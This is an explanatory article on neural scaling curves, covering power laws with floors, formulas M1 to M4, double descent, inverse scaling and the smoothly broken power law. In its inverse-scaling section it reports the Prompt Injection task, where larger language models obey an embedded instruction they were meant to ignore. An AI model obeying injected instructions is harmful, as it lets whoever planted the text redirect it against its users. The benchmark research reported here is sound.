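# Smoothly broken power laws for scaling curves that bend or reverse

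## What is a scaling curve, and which shapes can a simple power law not describe?

A scaling curve is a graph of how well a neural network performs as one training resource increases. The horizontal axis usually shows the number of parameters (the numbers in the network that training adjusts), the amount of training data, or the compute (the total arithmetic used in training). For a language model, the vertical axis most often shows the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the text that actually comes next. For an image classifier, it commonly shows the error rate, the share of images the network labels wrongly.

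Researchers draw scaling curves because large training runs are expensive. They train several small networks, fit a formula to the results, and use it to estimate how well a larger network would perform. They usually try a power law first, in which every doubling of scale cuts the error by the same percentage. Many measured curves follow a power law over a wide range, but others flatten and then drop, or reverse direction. In double descent, error falls, rises and falls again as scale grows. In inverse scaling, performance on some tasks gets worse with scale. The smoothly broken power law, a chain of power laws with gradual transitions between them, is an attempt to describe all these shapes with a single formula.

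### What goes on the axes

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) introduced the smoothly broken power law to neural networks. In that paper, the horizontal axis can show parameters, data, compute, training steps, input length, or the compute a finished model uses to answer. The vertical axis can show game ratings and translation scores as well as errors. Everything below assumes a measure for which lower is better, so a curve slopes downwards when performance improves.

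A scaling curve also depends on the choice of test. Most large networks are first pretrained, which means trained at length on a large general dataset, and then used for other tasks. In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) call performance upstream when the test data come from the pretraining distribution, and downstream when the data or the task was not part of pretraining. For example, in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) pretrained image classifiers on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 300 million images, and then measured their downstream performance at recognising bird species from 5, 10 or 25 labelled pictures per species.

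Upstream and downstream performance can move in opposite directions. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) found in *Scaling Vision Transformers* that a strong penalty on large weights in a network's last layer worsened upstream performance but improved downstream performance. Upstream loss typically follows a power law, but downstream performance is often harder to predict, which is partly why researchers seeking better formulas have concentrated on downstream curves.

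### The power law and its exponent

A power law is the relation y = b·x^(−c), where x is the scale, y is the error, b is a constant that sets the height of the curve, and c is the exponent. If x grows by some factor, y shrinks by that factor raised to the power c. For example, if x is the amount of data and c = 0.5, four times the data halves the error, and a hundred times the data cuts it to a tenth.

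Real exponents are mostly smaller than that. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, note that many theoretical studies predict an exponent of 0.5 or 1 for error against training data. In their own experiments at Baidu, on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, it usually settled between 0.07 and 0.35. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and got 0.095 for data, 0.076 for parameters and 0.050 for compute. The differences look slight, but their consequences are enormous:

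| Exponent c | Where the value comes from | Error left after doubling x | Growth in x that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | theory, higher value | 50% | 2 times |
| 0.5 | theory, lower value | 71% | 4 times |
| 0.128 | translation error against data, with model size growing alongside (Hestness and colleagues) | 92% | about 225 times |
| 0.095 | language-model loss against data (Kaplan and colleagues) | 94% | about 1,500 times |
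| 0.076 | language-model loss against parameters (Kaplan and colleagues) | 95% | about 9,100 times |
| 0.050 | language-model loss against compute (Kaplan and colleagues) | 97% | about 1 million times |

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of both sides of the power law gives log y = log b − c·log x, so a power law is a straight line with slope −c when both axes are logarithmic. The straightness of a measured scaling curve is an empirical regularity over a finite range. Because different regimes can have different slopes, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, treats the law as a local empirical model and not as a universal theorem.

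### The floor

Under a pure power law, error approaches zero as scale grows, but this is possible on few tasks. The usual fix is to add a constant, giving y = a + b·x^(−c). Error then approaches a, called the floor, as scale grows without limit. On logarithmic axes, plotting y against x no longer gives a straight line, but plotting y − a does, since log(y − a) = log b − c·log x.

With a floor of 0.10, b = 1 and c = 0.5, the error is 0.20 at x = 100 and 0.15 at x = 400. The part above the floor has halved, as before, but the total has dropped by only a quarter. By x = 10,000 the error is 0.11 and the curve looks nearly flat.

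Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted this formula to models of images, video and mathematics. For images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, their fit of loss against the number of parameters N is 3.12 + (N/80)^(−0.24). Going from one million to a hundred million parameters lowers the loss by about two per cent, from 3.22 to 3.15, but it cuts the part of the loss above the 3.12 floor by a factor of three, from 0.10 to 0.03. The researchers argued that this small remainder matters, because when they retrained their image models to classify pictures, classification kept improving with model size after the generative loss had nearly levelled off.

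The meaning of the floor depends on which quantity grows. Henighan and colleagues interpret their floor as the inherent randomness of the data, assuming that an infinitely large network with infinite data could model the data exactly. Hestness and colleagues kept the network at a fixed size and added data, so their floor is the error at which that network has run out of capacity, and a bigger network would have a lower floor. The floor is also hard to estimate. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues showed that power laws with exponents from about 0.24 to 0.40, each with its own floor, overlap almost completely on the same measurements but diverge at larger scale.

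### A bend on logarithmic axes is not an inflection point

A "turn" or "kink" in a scaling curve can mean either a bend on log-log axes or an inflection point, and a curve can easily have the first without the second. A bend on log-log axes is a change in the curve's steepness there. An inflection point is where the curve, drawn on linear axes, stops bending one way and starts bending the other, so that its second derivative changes sign. An error curve with an inflection point falls slowly at first, then faster and faster, and then levels off. A falling error curve that settles towards a floor without an inflection point is steepest at the very start, and each further unit of scale reduces the error by less than the one before.

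A pure power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes and has no inflection point on linear axes. A power law with a floor flattens, so it bends on logarithmic axes, but it still has no inflection point on linear axes.

The exact relation between the two needs one quantity, the local exponent s. This is the steepness of the curve on logarithmic axes at one particular scale, after subtraction of the floor. Differentiating y twice gives

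y″ = ((y − a)/x²) · (s² + s − s′),

where s′ is the rate at which s changes per unit of ln x, that is, per 2.7-fold growth in x. The curve bends downwards on linear axes only where s′ exceeds s(s + 1). Suppose the local exponent climbs from 0.1 to 0.3 while the data grow a hundredfold. On log-log paper the steepening is plain to see. But s climbs by only about 0.04 per unit of ln x, and s(s + 1) is at least 0.11 throughout, so on linear axes the curve has no inflection point at all. An inflection needs a steepening that is fast as well as large.

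### The four earlier formulas

Caballero and colleagues compared their broken power law with four earlier formulas, which they numbered M1 to M4, following Alabdulmohsin and colleagues. The formulas below use a common notation, in which a is the floor and b and c are positive.

**M1** is the pure power law, y = b·x^(−c). Kaplan and colleagues used it for all three of their main laws. They saw no deviation from it at the upper end, though they noted that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero. The 2022 paper by Caballero and colleagues credits Kaplan and colleagues with M2, which adds a constant, but the Kaplan equations have no such constant. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues classify those equations as M1, and *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) likewise says that later studies added the constant.

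**M2** is the power law with a floor, y = a + b·x^(−c). It goes back to Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, a paper from AT&T Bell Laboratories that others usually cite as 1994. They wanted to decide which of several classifiers to train for weeks on a full database. Plotting y − a as a straight line requires knowing a, so they used the training error as well to estimate it. They assumed that test error falls towards the floor as a + b/x^c while training error rises towards it as a − b/x^c. The sum of the two is then 2a, which gives the floor, and the difference is 2b/x^c, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. They tried the method on a new network for reading handwritten digits, with three measurements on training sets of up to 12,000 patterns. They predicted that at 60,000 patterns the new network would make less than half the errors of the old one. They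 then ran the full training, and the result agreed well with the prediction.

Hestness and colleagues later found that M2 fitted two translation networks of fixed size to within 0.6 per cent, with exponents of 0.36 and 0.30. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) applied the same form to error as a function of model size. Hestness and colleagues also described a region that M2 does not cover, where a network has so little data that it does hardly better than guessing and the power law does not yet hold.

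**M3** refers to two formulas. Zhai and colleagues plotted the error of image classifiers against training compute on logarithmic axes and saw a straight line for over two orders of magnitude, with flattening at both ends. The largest models' error did not tend towards zero. The smallest model did better than a power law would predict, since even a trivial strategy such as always guessing the most common class gets some answers right. Zhai and colleagues therefore added a floor a and shifted the horizontal axis by h, which gives y = a + b·(x + h)^(−c). The curve stays flat while x is much smaller than h.

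*Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) uses a different formula for machine translation, y = b·(1/x + h)^c. The constant h has almost no effect at small scale and sets the floor, b·h^c, at large scale. The transition comes where h·x is about 1. Below that point, loss fell roughly as x^(−1/4) in the paper's experiments, and above it the remaining gap to the floor shrinks as 1/x.

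Caballero and colleagues write M3 in two ways. Their text uses the shifted form of Zhai and colleagues, while their table of derivatives and their proof use a 1/x form with an extra additive constant. Their comparison figures for M1 to M4 came from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, whose M3 is the 1/x formula of Bansal and colleagues without the extra constant. Below, M3 means y = a + b·(1/x + h)^c, which covers both 1/x versions.

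**M4** is the formula that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed to take in the guessing stage too:

(y − a)/(g − y)^k = b·x^(−c),

where g is the error of random guessing and k is zero or more. They began with y as a weighted average of g and a, with the weight sliding from guessing towards the floor as x grows, which gives the case k = 1. They then freed k so that k = 0 would return M2 exactly. To test the formula they built a toy problem whose floor they knew: points on a sphere in 100 dimensions, with one label in five flipped at random, so that no classifier can get below an error of 0.2. M2 recovered the right power law only when every measurement already lay in the final power-law stage. M4 did so even when the measurements included the early, near-guessing stage. One toy problem is thin evidence for real networks, but it does isolate the weakness of M2.

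### Why M1, M2 and M3 can neither turn nor inflect

The proof takes two derivatives. The first shows whether a curve can turn from falling to rising, for which y′ must change sign. The second shows whether it can inflect, for which y″ must. For M1 and M2 alike,

y′ = −b·c·x^(−c−1) and y″ = b·c·(c + 1)·x^(−c−2).

The floor is a constant, so it doesn't affect the derivatives. Since x, b and c are all positive, y′ is negative and y″ is positive everywhere. The curve therefore always falls, and its slope becomes less steep as x increases.

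For M3 the algebra is longer and the outcome identical:

y′ = −b·c·x^(−c−1)·(1 + h·x)^(c−1)

y″ = b·c·x^(−c−2)·(1 + h·x)^(c−2)·(c + 1 + 2h·x).

Every factor is positive apart from the leading minus sign in y′. The shifted form of Zhai and colleagues is M2 moved horizontally, so confusing the two versions doesn't affect the conclusion.

The proof depends on the restriction on signs. If b may be negative and c may lie below −1, the last bracket in y″ reaches zero at x = (|c| − 1)/(2h), and the same expression does inflect. For example, y = 3/4 − (1/2)·(1/x + 1)^(−2) falls in an S-shape from 3/4 to 1/4 with its inflection at x = 1/2. Caballero and colleagues state the restriction, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues impose it in their definition of M3. The proof shows that M3 as people actually fit it cannot inflect. No choice of signs lets M3 turn, because y′ never changes sign.

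### Why M4 can inflect but not turn

M4 defines y only implicitly, but it is easy to solve for x, and the solution gives exactly one x for each y. M4 therefore cannot describe a curve that turns, because such a curve reaches the same y at two different values of x. This also follows directly from the formula. Its left side grows as y rises from a towards g, and its right side shrinks as x grows, so a larger x always goes with a smaller y.

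It can inflect, however. Caballero and colleagues give the example k = 1, b = 1, c = 2, with a guessing level of 3/4 and a floor of 1/4. The formula becomes (y − 1/4)/(3/4 − y) = 1/x². Multiplying out and collecting the terms in y gives

y = 1/4 + (1/2)/(1 + x²).

Its derivatives are y′ = −x/(1 + x²)² and y″ = (3x² − 1)/(1 + x²)³. The second derivative changes from negative to positive when 3x² = 1, so the inflection point is at x = 1/√3, about 0.58, where y = 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8.

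| x | y | slope on linear axes | local exponent s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.745 | −0.098 | 0.02 |
| 0.58 | 0.625 | −0.325 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.500 | −0.250 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.300 | −0.030 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.255 | −0.001 | 1.98 |

The linear slope is steepest at the inflection and fades after it, but the local exponent keeps climbing towards 2. So both readings are correct: progress peaked at 0.58 on the linear plot, and the curve was still getting steeper at 3 on the floor-subtracted logarithmic plot.

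Taking the second derivative shows that M4 has an inflection point exactly when k is greater than 0 and less than c. Near the guessing level, the improvement g − y grows in proportion to x^(c/k), so the curve bends downwards there only if c/k is greater than 1. With c around 0.3, typical of the measured exponents above, k must lie in the narrow range between 0 and 0.3, close to the value at which M4 reduces to M2.

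M1 to M4 cannot describe double descent, where error falls, rises and then falls again, passing through some levels at three different scales. Whatever their constants, they can at best fit a steadily falling curve through the hump.

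## Which measured scaling curves bend, dip or rise?

Researchers have measured scaling curves that change direction in image classification, translation, question answering and step-by-step reasoning. The names for these shapes are easy to confuse because some researchers plot error and others plot accuracy. In statistics, a "U-shaped curve" means test error that falls and then rises. In work on language models, "U-shaped scaling" means accuracy that falls and then rises, which looks like a hump on a plot of error.

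| Name | Usual vertical axis | Shape on that axis | Shape as error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double descent | test error or loss | falls, rises, falls | the same |
| Inverse scaling | accuracy | falls | rises |
| U-shaped scaling | accuracy | falls, then rises | rises, then falls |
| Inverted-U scaling | accuracy, or loss with its sign reversed | rises, then falls | falls, then rises |

Every row contains a stretch where error rises with scale, and M1 to M4 have no such stretch.

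### Double descent as networks grow

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found that test error, the error on unseen data, fell, rose and then fell again as models gained parameters. They named this shape double descent. The first fall and the rise match the textbook view, in which error rises once a model starts to fit accidents of its training data.

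Their clearest case is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting values, so only the second layer is trained. They trained it on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and varied the number of units, or features, in the first layer. As features were added, test error followed the textbook U-shaped curve, falling and then rising to a peak at 10,000 features, equal to the number of training images, where the classifier was useless. With still more features, the error fell below the minimum of the U. Error was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features.

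In an ordinary two-layer network with all its weights trained on 4,000 images of digits, the turning point came at about 40,000 parameters, which is the number of images times the ten possible digits. A network of that size has only about 50 hidden units. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, gave a similar curve as the trees grew in size and number.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the effect to work by Manfred Opper about three decades before it was named, and shows it in both a linear model and a neural network.

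Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for double descent in the larger networks that practitioners were using. They trained versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, at widths up to the usual value and plotted test error against width. Each version made 4,000 passes through the data. The images came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. In some runs the researchers deliberately mislabelled between 5 and 20 per cent of the training images.

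With clean labels, the CIFAR-10 curve for ResNet18 had only a plateau in the middle, but wrong labels turned the plateau into a peak. The CIFAR-100 curve had a peak even with clean labels. The curves for translation networks also had a peak. They plot perplexity, a form of the loss for which lower is better. The peak occurs roughly where a network is only just large enough to fit its training set, so more wrong labels or more training images move it towards larger networks.

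### Double descent with longer training and with more data

Nakkiran and colleagues also held the network fixed and plotted test error against training time. For small networks, error fell throughout. For medium-sized ones, it fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. For large ones, it fell, rose and fell again. In some runs with 10 per cent of the labels wrong, the second descent reached a lower error than the first.

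The evidence for a peak over training time is narrower. Their summary of experiments lists one only where the training set contained deliberate label errors. Every setting they checked with clean labels lacked one, including the CIFAR-100 and translation settings where a peak did appear as the network grew.

Their results on data bear most directly on scaling curves, because training data is often the horizontal axis. More data generally lowers test error, but it also moves the peak towards larger networks. A network larger than the peak size can therefore end up at the peak when its training set grows. For translation from German to English, some network sizes had a higher test loss after training on 18,000 samples than on 4,000. Plots of loss against the number of samples for two fixed network sizes both had a range where extra data increased the loss.

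In image classification, the same two effects roughly cancelled. For a range of sizes of a small five-layer network, training on four times as many CIFAR-10 images did not improve test error. A power law fitted only to these results would have an exponent near zero, although much smaller or larger networks still improved with more data.

The effect does not require a deep network. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes it in a linear model with a fixed number of input dimensions as the number of samples grows. Nakkiran and colleagues also found it in random-feature models trained on images of clothing, where test error always peaked when the number of samples equalled the number of features.

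### What early stopping and regularisation remove

Most of the curves above come from networks trained to completion. Practitioners often use early stopping instead, ending training when error on separate data is lowest. Nakkiran and colleagues report that many of their peaks disappear with the best possible early stopping. An exception was ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, where error still peaked as the network grew. They found no case where more data hurt under optimal early stopping, though they knew of no reason to rule one out.

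Regularisation, such as penalising large weights, has had more mixed results. In one CIFAR-10 setting with 20 per cent wrong labels, the peaks over network size and training time both remained despite a weight penalty. The strength of the penalty may well matter. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026), which reports double descent in networks that generate data by removing noise step by step, cites a 2021 paper by Nakkiran and others, *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*.

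Early stopping may explain why double descent rarely appears in the scaling curves that guide large training runs. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent is generally absent from scaling studies of language models and image classifiers, including those by Kaplan and colleagues and by Zhai and colleagues.

Another likely reason is that those networks are too small for their data. By the rule of thumb of Belkin and colleagues, a network needs about as many parameters as its number of training examples times the number of possible answers to fit its training set exactly. They estimated that ImageNet, with about a million images in a thousand classes, might take a billion parameters, more than many networks for that dataset had. Google's language model PaLM had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens (words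 or pieces of words). Each token counts as an example with thousands of possible answers, so by this rule PaLM is far too small to reach any peak. The rule is only a rough guide at that size because it was drawn from small networks and handwritten digits.

### Inverse scaling on downstream tasks

Language models' scaling curves can reverse direction on downstream tasks while the upstream loss keeps falling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that offered cash for tasks on which larger models do worse. Entrants had to submit at least 300 test questions and a plot of results on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to weed out tasks that exploited a quirk of GPT-3. Training compute for the models in the study ranged from about 10^18 to 10^23 arithmetic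 operations.

The contest drew 99 submissions. Eleven won a third prize, and none met the standard for a second or grand prize, which required, among other things, a strong demonstration that the failure mattered in the real world. The plots show accuracy for ten of the winners and loss with its sign reversed for the other, Prompt Injection, so inverse scaling appears as a falling line in all of them.

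People find most of these tasks easy. In one, the model must give the first digit of π after π is redefined as 462. In another, it must produce a quotation that starts like a famous one but ends with a different word. Negation QA consists of ordinary quiz questions with "not" inserted. In Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was sensible. The sensible bets in the worked examples all paid off, but in the final question the outcome doesn't match the quality of the bet.

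A wrong answer key could by itself make a task show inverse scaling. McKenzie and colleagues note that a true-or-false quiz with its labels swapped would almost certainly do so. They therefore paid workers to answer a sample of at least 50 questions from each task, and the workers agreed with the key on 98 to 100 per cent of them.

The size of the effect varied between tasks and model families. On Modus Tollens, a test of a simple logical inference, small models in most families scored near 100 per cent and large ones near zero. That drop is less informative than it looks, because the correct answer to every question is "Yes", so a model with any leaning towards "No" gets them all wrong. Negation QA has a more typical curve. Small models scored at about chance, and many families did worse than chance from roughly 10^22 operations upwards.

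M4 cannot fit scores below chance, because its predicted error starts at the guessing level and cannot rise above it. On a two-option question, for example, an accuracy of 29 per cent is an error of 71 per cent, while guessing gives an error of 50 per cent.

Prompt Injection has a different shape. The model must copy out or capitalise sentences, one of which contains an instruction that it should ignore. Loss was high for small models, lower at about 10^21 operations, and then rose again. McKenzie and colleagues think that the small models could not do the copying at all, while the large ones had become good enough at following instructions to obey the wrong one. The choice of axis may matter here too, because loss can rise when a model puts more probability on a wrong answer it would have given anyway, which would not change its accuracy.

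### What larger models and better prompts changed

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the eleven winning tasks on PaLM, whose largest version used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. They kept the contest's prompts and scoring. The table shows per cent correct, except in the last row, which shows loss.

| Task | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | Label given |
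|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs (rounding numbers) | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction (copying text that contains an error) | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Negation QA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap (altered quotations) | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
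| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | inverse |
| Into the Unknown (choosing useful new information) | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | inverse |
| Pattern Matching Suppression (breaking a repeated pattern) | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | inverse |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | positive |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | inverse |

Performance fell and then rose on six of the eleven tasks, kept falling on four, and improved throughout on Repetitive Algebra. Extending the ten falling curves in a straight line would have missed the six reversals.

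Although six tasks are labelled U-shaped, the largest model still did worse than the smallest on four of them. It did better on the other two, Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs. The labels also involve some judgement. Loss on Prompt Injection forms a hump, falling from 2.2 to 1.7 at the last increase in model size, but the task is labelled inverse.

Each curve has only four points, unevenly spaced. The smallest PaLM trained on 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion, so the first step changes both the amount of data and the size of the network. Compute grows about 150 times in that step and eight or nine times in each later one. One wrong point can change whether a curve counts as U-shaped. An early version of the paper counted two U-shaped tasks, instead of three, among the contest's four first-round winners because Wei had swapped two tasks' results for the 62-billion-parameter model.

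Across the ten tasks scored by accuracy, the mean follows a U shape, falling from 52.7 per cent to 36.5 and then rising to 40.3 and 55.9. The average hides the fact that ten of the sixteen points lost at the first step come from one task, Modus Tollens, where every answer is "Yes".

Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier distractor task. In Negation QA, the distractor is answering the question as if the "not" were absent. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium models do the distractor task well and so get the real question wrong, while large models can answer the real question. This explanation fits accuracy that falls and then rises with model size, and McKenzie and colleagues propose much the same mechanism for some of their tasks. Wei and colleagues call their explanation speculative and did not test it.

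McKenzie and colleagues add some evidence from GPT-4, which OpenAI released after the contest. It did well on Modus Tollens, Into the Unknown and Repetitive Algebra. Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100 per cent with GPT-4. On Memo Trap, GPT-4 still scored below chance. McKenzie and colleagues were unsure, though, whether GPT-4 belongs to the same model series as its predecessors.

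Wei and colleagues also put one solved example in front of each question, and the curves for the four tasks that still showed inverse scaling became U-shaped or flat. The largest model's accuracy on Redefine rose from 44 to 69 per cent. But when every question came with the same hand-picked example instead of a random one, accuracy on Pattern Matching Suppression stayed near zero for the larger models.

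A worked example with its reasoning written out step by step helped more, raising the largest PaLM to 89 per cent on Negation QA and 83 per cent on Into the Unknown. On Sig Figs, adding the reasoning to the example lowered the score from 72.8 per cent to 32.5 per cent. McKenzie and colleagues likewise found that extra examples improved the trend on most tasks but made every model worse on Sig Figs.

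The shape of a downstream curve therefore depends on both the task and the prompt. Two researchers who word the same questions differently may need different formulas to fit their results.

### Inverse scaling with longer reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the length of that reasoning can also be increased. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. They tested nine models available by July 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. The horizontal axis shows the average number of reasoning tokens, and the vertical axis shows accuracy for the counting tasks below.

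In the simplest task, the model reads a statement like "you have an apple and an orange" along with one to five irrelevant passages, and must say how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. The irrelevant passages are statements about probabilities in one version and snippets of computer code in the other. Each version has 2,500 questions.

The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled set-up, they asked for a set number of reasoning tokens, such as 1,024 or 4,096. In the natural set-up, they asked each question five times without mentioning length, ranked the five responses from shortest to longest, and calculated accuracy at each rank. They counted a change as a trend only if accuracy moved by more than two percentage points and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

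Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell as it reasoned for longer, from nearly 100 per cent to between 85 and 90 with the probability statements, and to about 80 with the code snippets in the controlled set-up. R1's accuracy dropped from 70 to 30 per cent on questions with five irrelevant statements, but only in the natural set-up. OpenAI's o3 was mostly stable with the probability statements. Its accuracy with the code snippets in the controlled set-up improved as it reasoned for longer, though from a lower level.

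The controlled results are better evidence that length itself causes the decline. In the natural set-up, a response may be long because the model has already gone wrong. R1's results support this explanation, since its steep drop disappeared when the researchers set the length themselves. The explanation fits Claude Opus 4 less well, because its performance declines in both set-ups.

Gema and colleagues had to construct these tasks because accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high however long the reasoning. Even the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, on which larger models had done worse, showed very little decline with longer reasoning. Accuracy on a task can therefore fall with model size but stay nearly flat with reasoning length. A few solved examples also largely corrected the errors in a grade-prediction task, where longer reasoning had led models to rely on misleading features.

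Changes to training can also reduce the effect, according to one study. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes models that answer questions about sound. The untrained model's accuracy collapsed as its reasoning got longer, and ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, left it erratic. When the researchers also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose steadily to 76.5 per cent. When they added a penalty for needlessly long reasoning, accuracy peaked at 77.1 per cent, with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

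### How common are irregular curves?

The contest's results can't settle this question, because its entrants looked for failures. Studies that start with ordinary tests and count how many curves bend, dip or rise are a better guide.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 questions on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, out of 1,485 taken from five well-known benchmarks, or about 8 per cent. The share runs from 3.9 per cent for science and mathematics questions to 11.3 per cent for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The paper also reports a very large average effect on those 115 questions. Some of that size must come from selection, because the average covers only questions on which larger models happened to do worse. The share is the more useful figure, though it may also be partly due to chance.

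In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) count whole tasks, using published results from Gadre and colleagues. Gadre's group trained language models of many sizes on several text collections and scored them on 46 established tests. For each test, Lourie and colleagues plotted accuracy against validation loss, the loss on general text the model has not seen. Many researchers use that loss as a stand-in for scale, because models that reach the same loss by different routes tend to do about equally well on other tasks.

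They found that 18 of the 46 tasks (39 per cent) improved smoothly enough for a simple formula to describe them. The other 28 (61 per cent) fell into five irregular groups. The last column below is an assessment of whether a more flexible formula could help.

| Group | Definition used by Lourie and colleagues | Would a more flexible formula help? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | performance rises with little scatter around the trend | not needed |
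| Inverse | performance falls as loss improves | yes, if it allows error to rise |
| Nonmonotonic | performance switches between rising and falling | yes, if it allows turns |
| Breakthrough | flat at first, then an abrupt rise, then a plateau | yes, if it allows a sharp break |
| Noisy | performance rises but varies greatly around the trend | no, the scatter is the problem |
| Trendless | flat, or too noisy to show a trend | no |

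So the 61 per cent is an upper limit on how many of these tasks a formula with breaks could rescue.

If a curve reverses direction when plotted against loss, it also reverses when plotted against compute, as long as loss falls steadily as compute grows, because relabelling the axis doesn't change the order of the points. But stretching the axis can create or remove an inflection point, so a "breakthrough" against loss may look gradual against compute, or the other way round.

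Lourie and colleagues sorted the curves by eye. They argue that researchers who disagree about particular curves would disagree just as much about a formal rule. That's a fair point, but it means another reader might get a share noticeably different from 39 per cent.

More troublingly, Lourie and colleagues found that a task can change groups when a different team runs the experiment. Ten of their tasks also appear in a study by Magnusson and colleagues, which used 200 saved models with between 20 million and 1 billion parameters. Lourie and colleagues put both sets of results on the same loss scale and show three of the ten tasks on which the trends differ. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, was nonmonotonic in the first study and followed a clean law in the second, but the two studies used different models, prompts and numbers of answer choices. BoolQ was trendless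 in the second study, apparently only because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

The choice of validation text also matters. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, models trained on two different text collections followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, but different curves when they measured it on computer code.

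Gadre and colleagues plotted one further test, SIQA, only for completeness and left it out of their analysis. The software they used had contained the wrong answers for it, and the correction came too late for at least some of their runs.

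## How does the smoothly broken power law work?

On logarithmic axes, many of the curves above run nearly straight, bend, and then run nearly straight again at another slope. A smoothly broken power law has the same structure. It starts as an ordinary power law, and each break multiplies it by a factor that has almost no effect well below the break and changes the slope well above it.

### The equation and its constants

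Caballero and colleagues call their version the broken neural scaling law, or BNSL. With one break it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f).

Each further break adds another bracket of the same kind with its own c, d and f, so the equation for n breaks is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ),

where ∏ means that the brackets for i = 1 to n multiply together.

When x is much smaller than d, the term (x/d)^(1/f) is close to zero, the bracket is close to 1, and the curve still follows the first power law. When x is much larger than d, the 1 inside the bracket no longer matters, the two f's cancel, and the bracket becomes (x/d)^(−c₁). Multiplying by this second power law adds c₁ to the exponent.

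| Constant | What it sets |
|---|---|
| a | the floor |
| b | the height of the first power law |
| c₀ | the exponent before the first break |
| cᵢ | the change in the exponent at break i: positive makes the curve steeper, negative makes it flatter or turns it upwards |
| dᵢ | the break location, where half of that change has happened |
| fᵢ | the break width |

With no breaks, the function reduces to a + b·x^(−c₀), which is M2. If the curve starts with a flat stretch where the network only guesses, c₀ = 0 and b is the guessing error minus the floor a.

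The curve approaches the floor a as x grows only if the sum of the c's is positive. If the sum is zero, a one-break curve levels off above a, at the height the first power law had reached at x = d. If the sum is negative, the predicted error rises without limit. An error rate can't do that, so a fitted curve that ends on a rising stretch must become inaccurate at some larger scale.

The equation has three constants, a, b and c₀, plus three more for each break, for a total of 3 + 3n with n breaks. With one break it has six constants. M3 and M4 have four each, not counting the guessing level in M4, which is usually known.

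The one-break version is still in use. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a paper on scaling the predictive models that robots use, applies it to loss against training compute, with a slope that changes from −α to −(α + β) at the break. According to the paper, this assumes that model size and data affect the loss only through total compute. Any formula with a single x makes a similar assumption.

In their 2026 paper, Caballero and colleagues rewrote the bracket as (1 + (x^c/d)^|1/f|)^(−f). For a single x, this form can produce exactly the same curves, but the constants have different values. The 2022 width equals |f|/c and the 2022 break location equals d^(1/c), where d and f are the 2026 constants. Below, d and f have their 2022 meanings.

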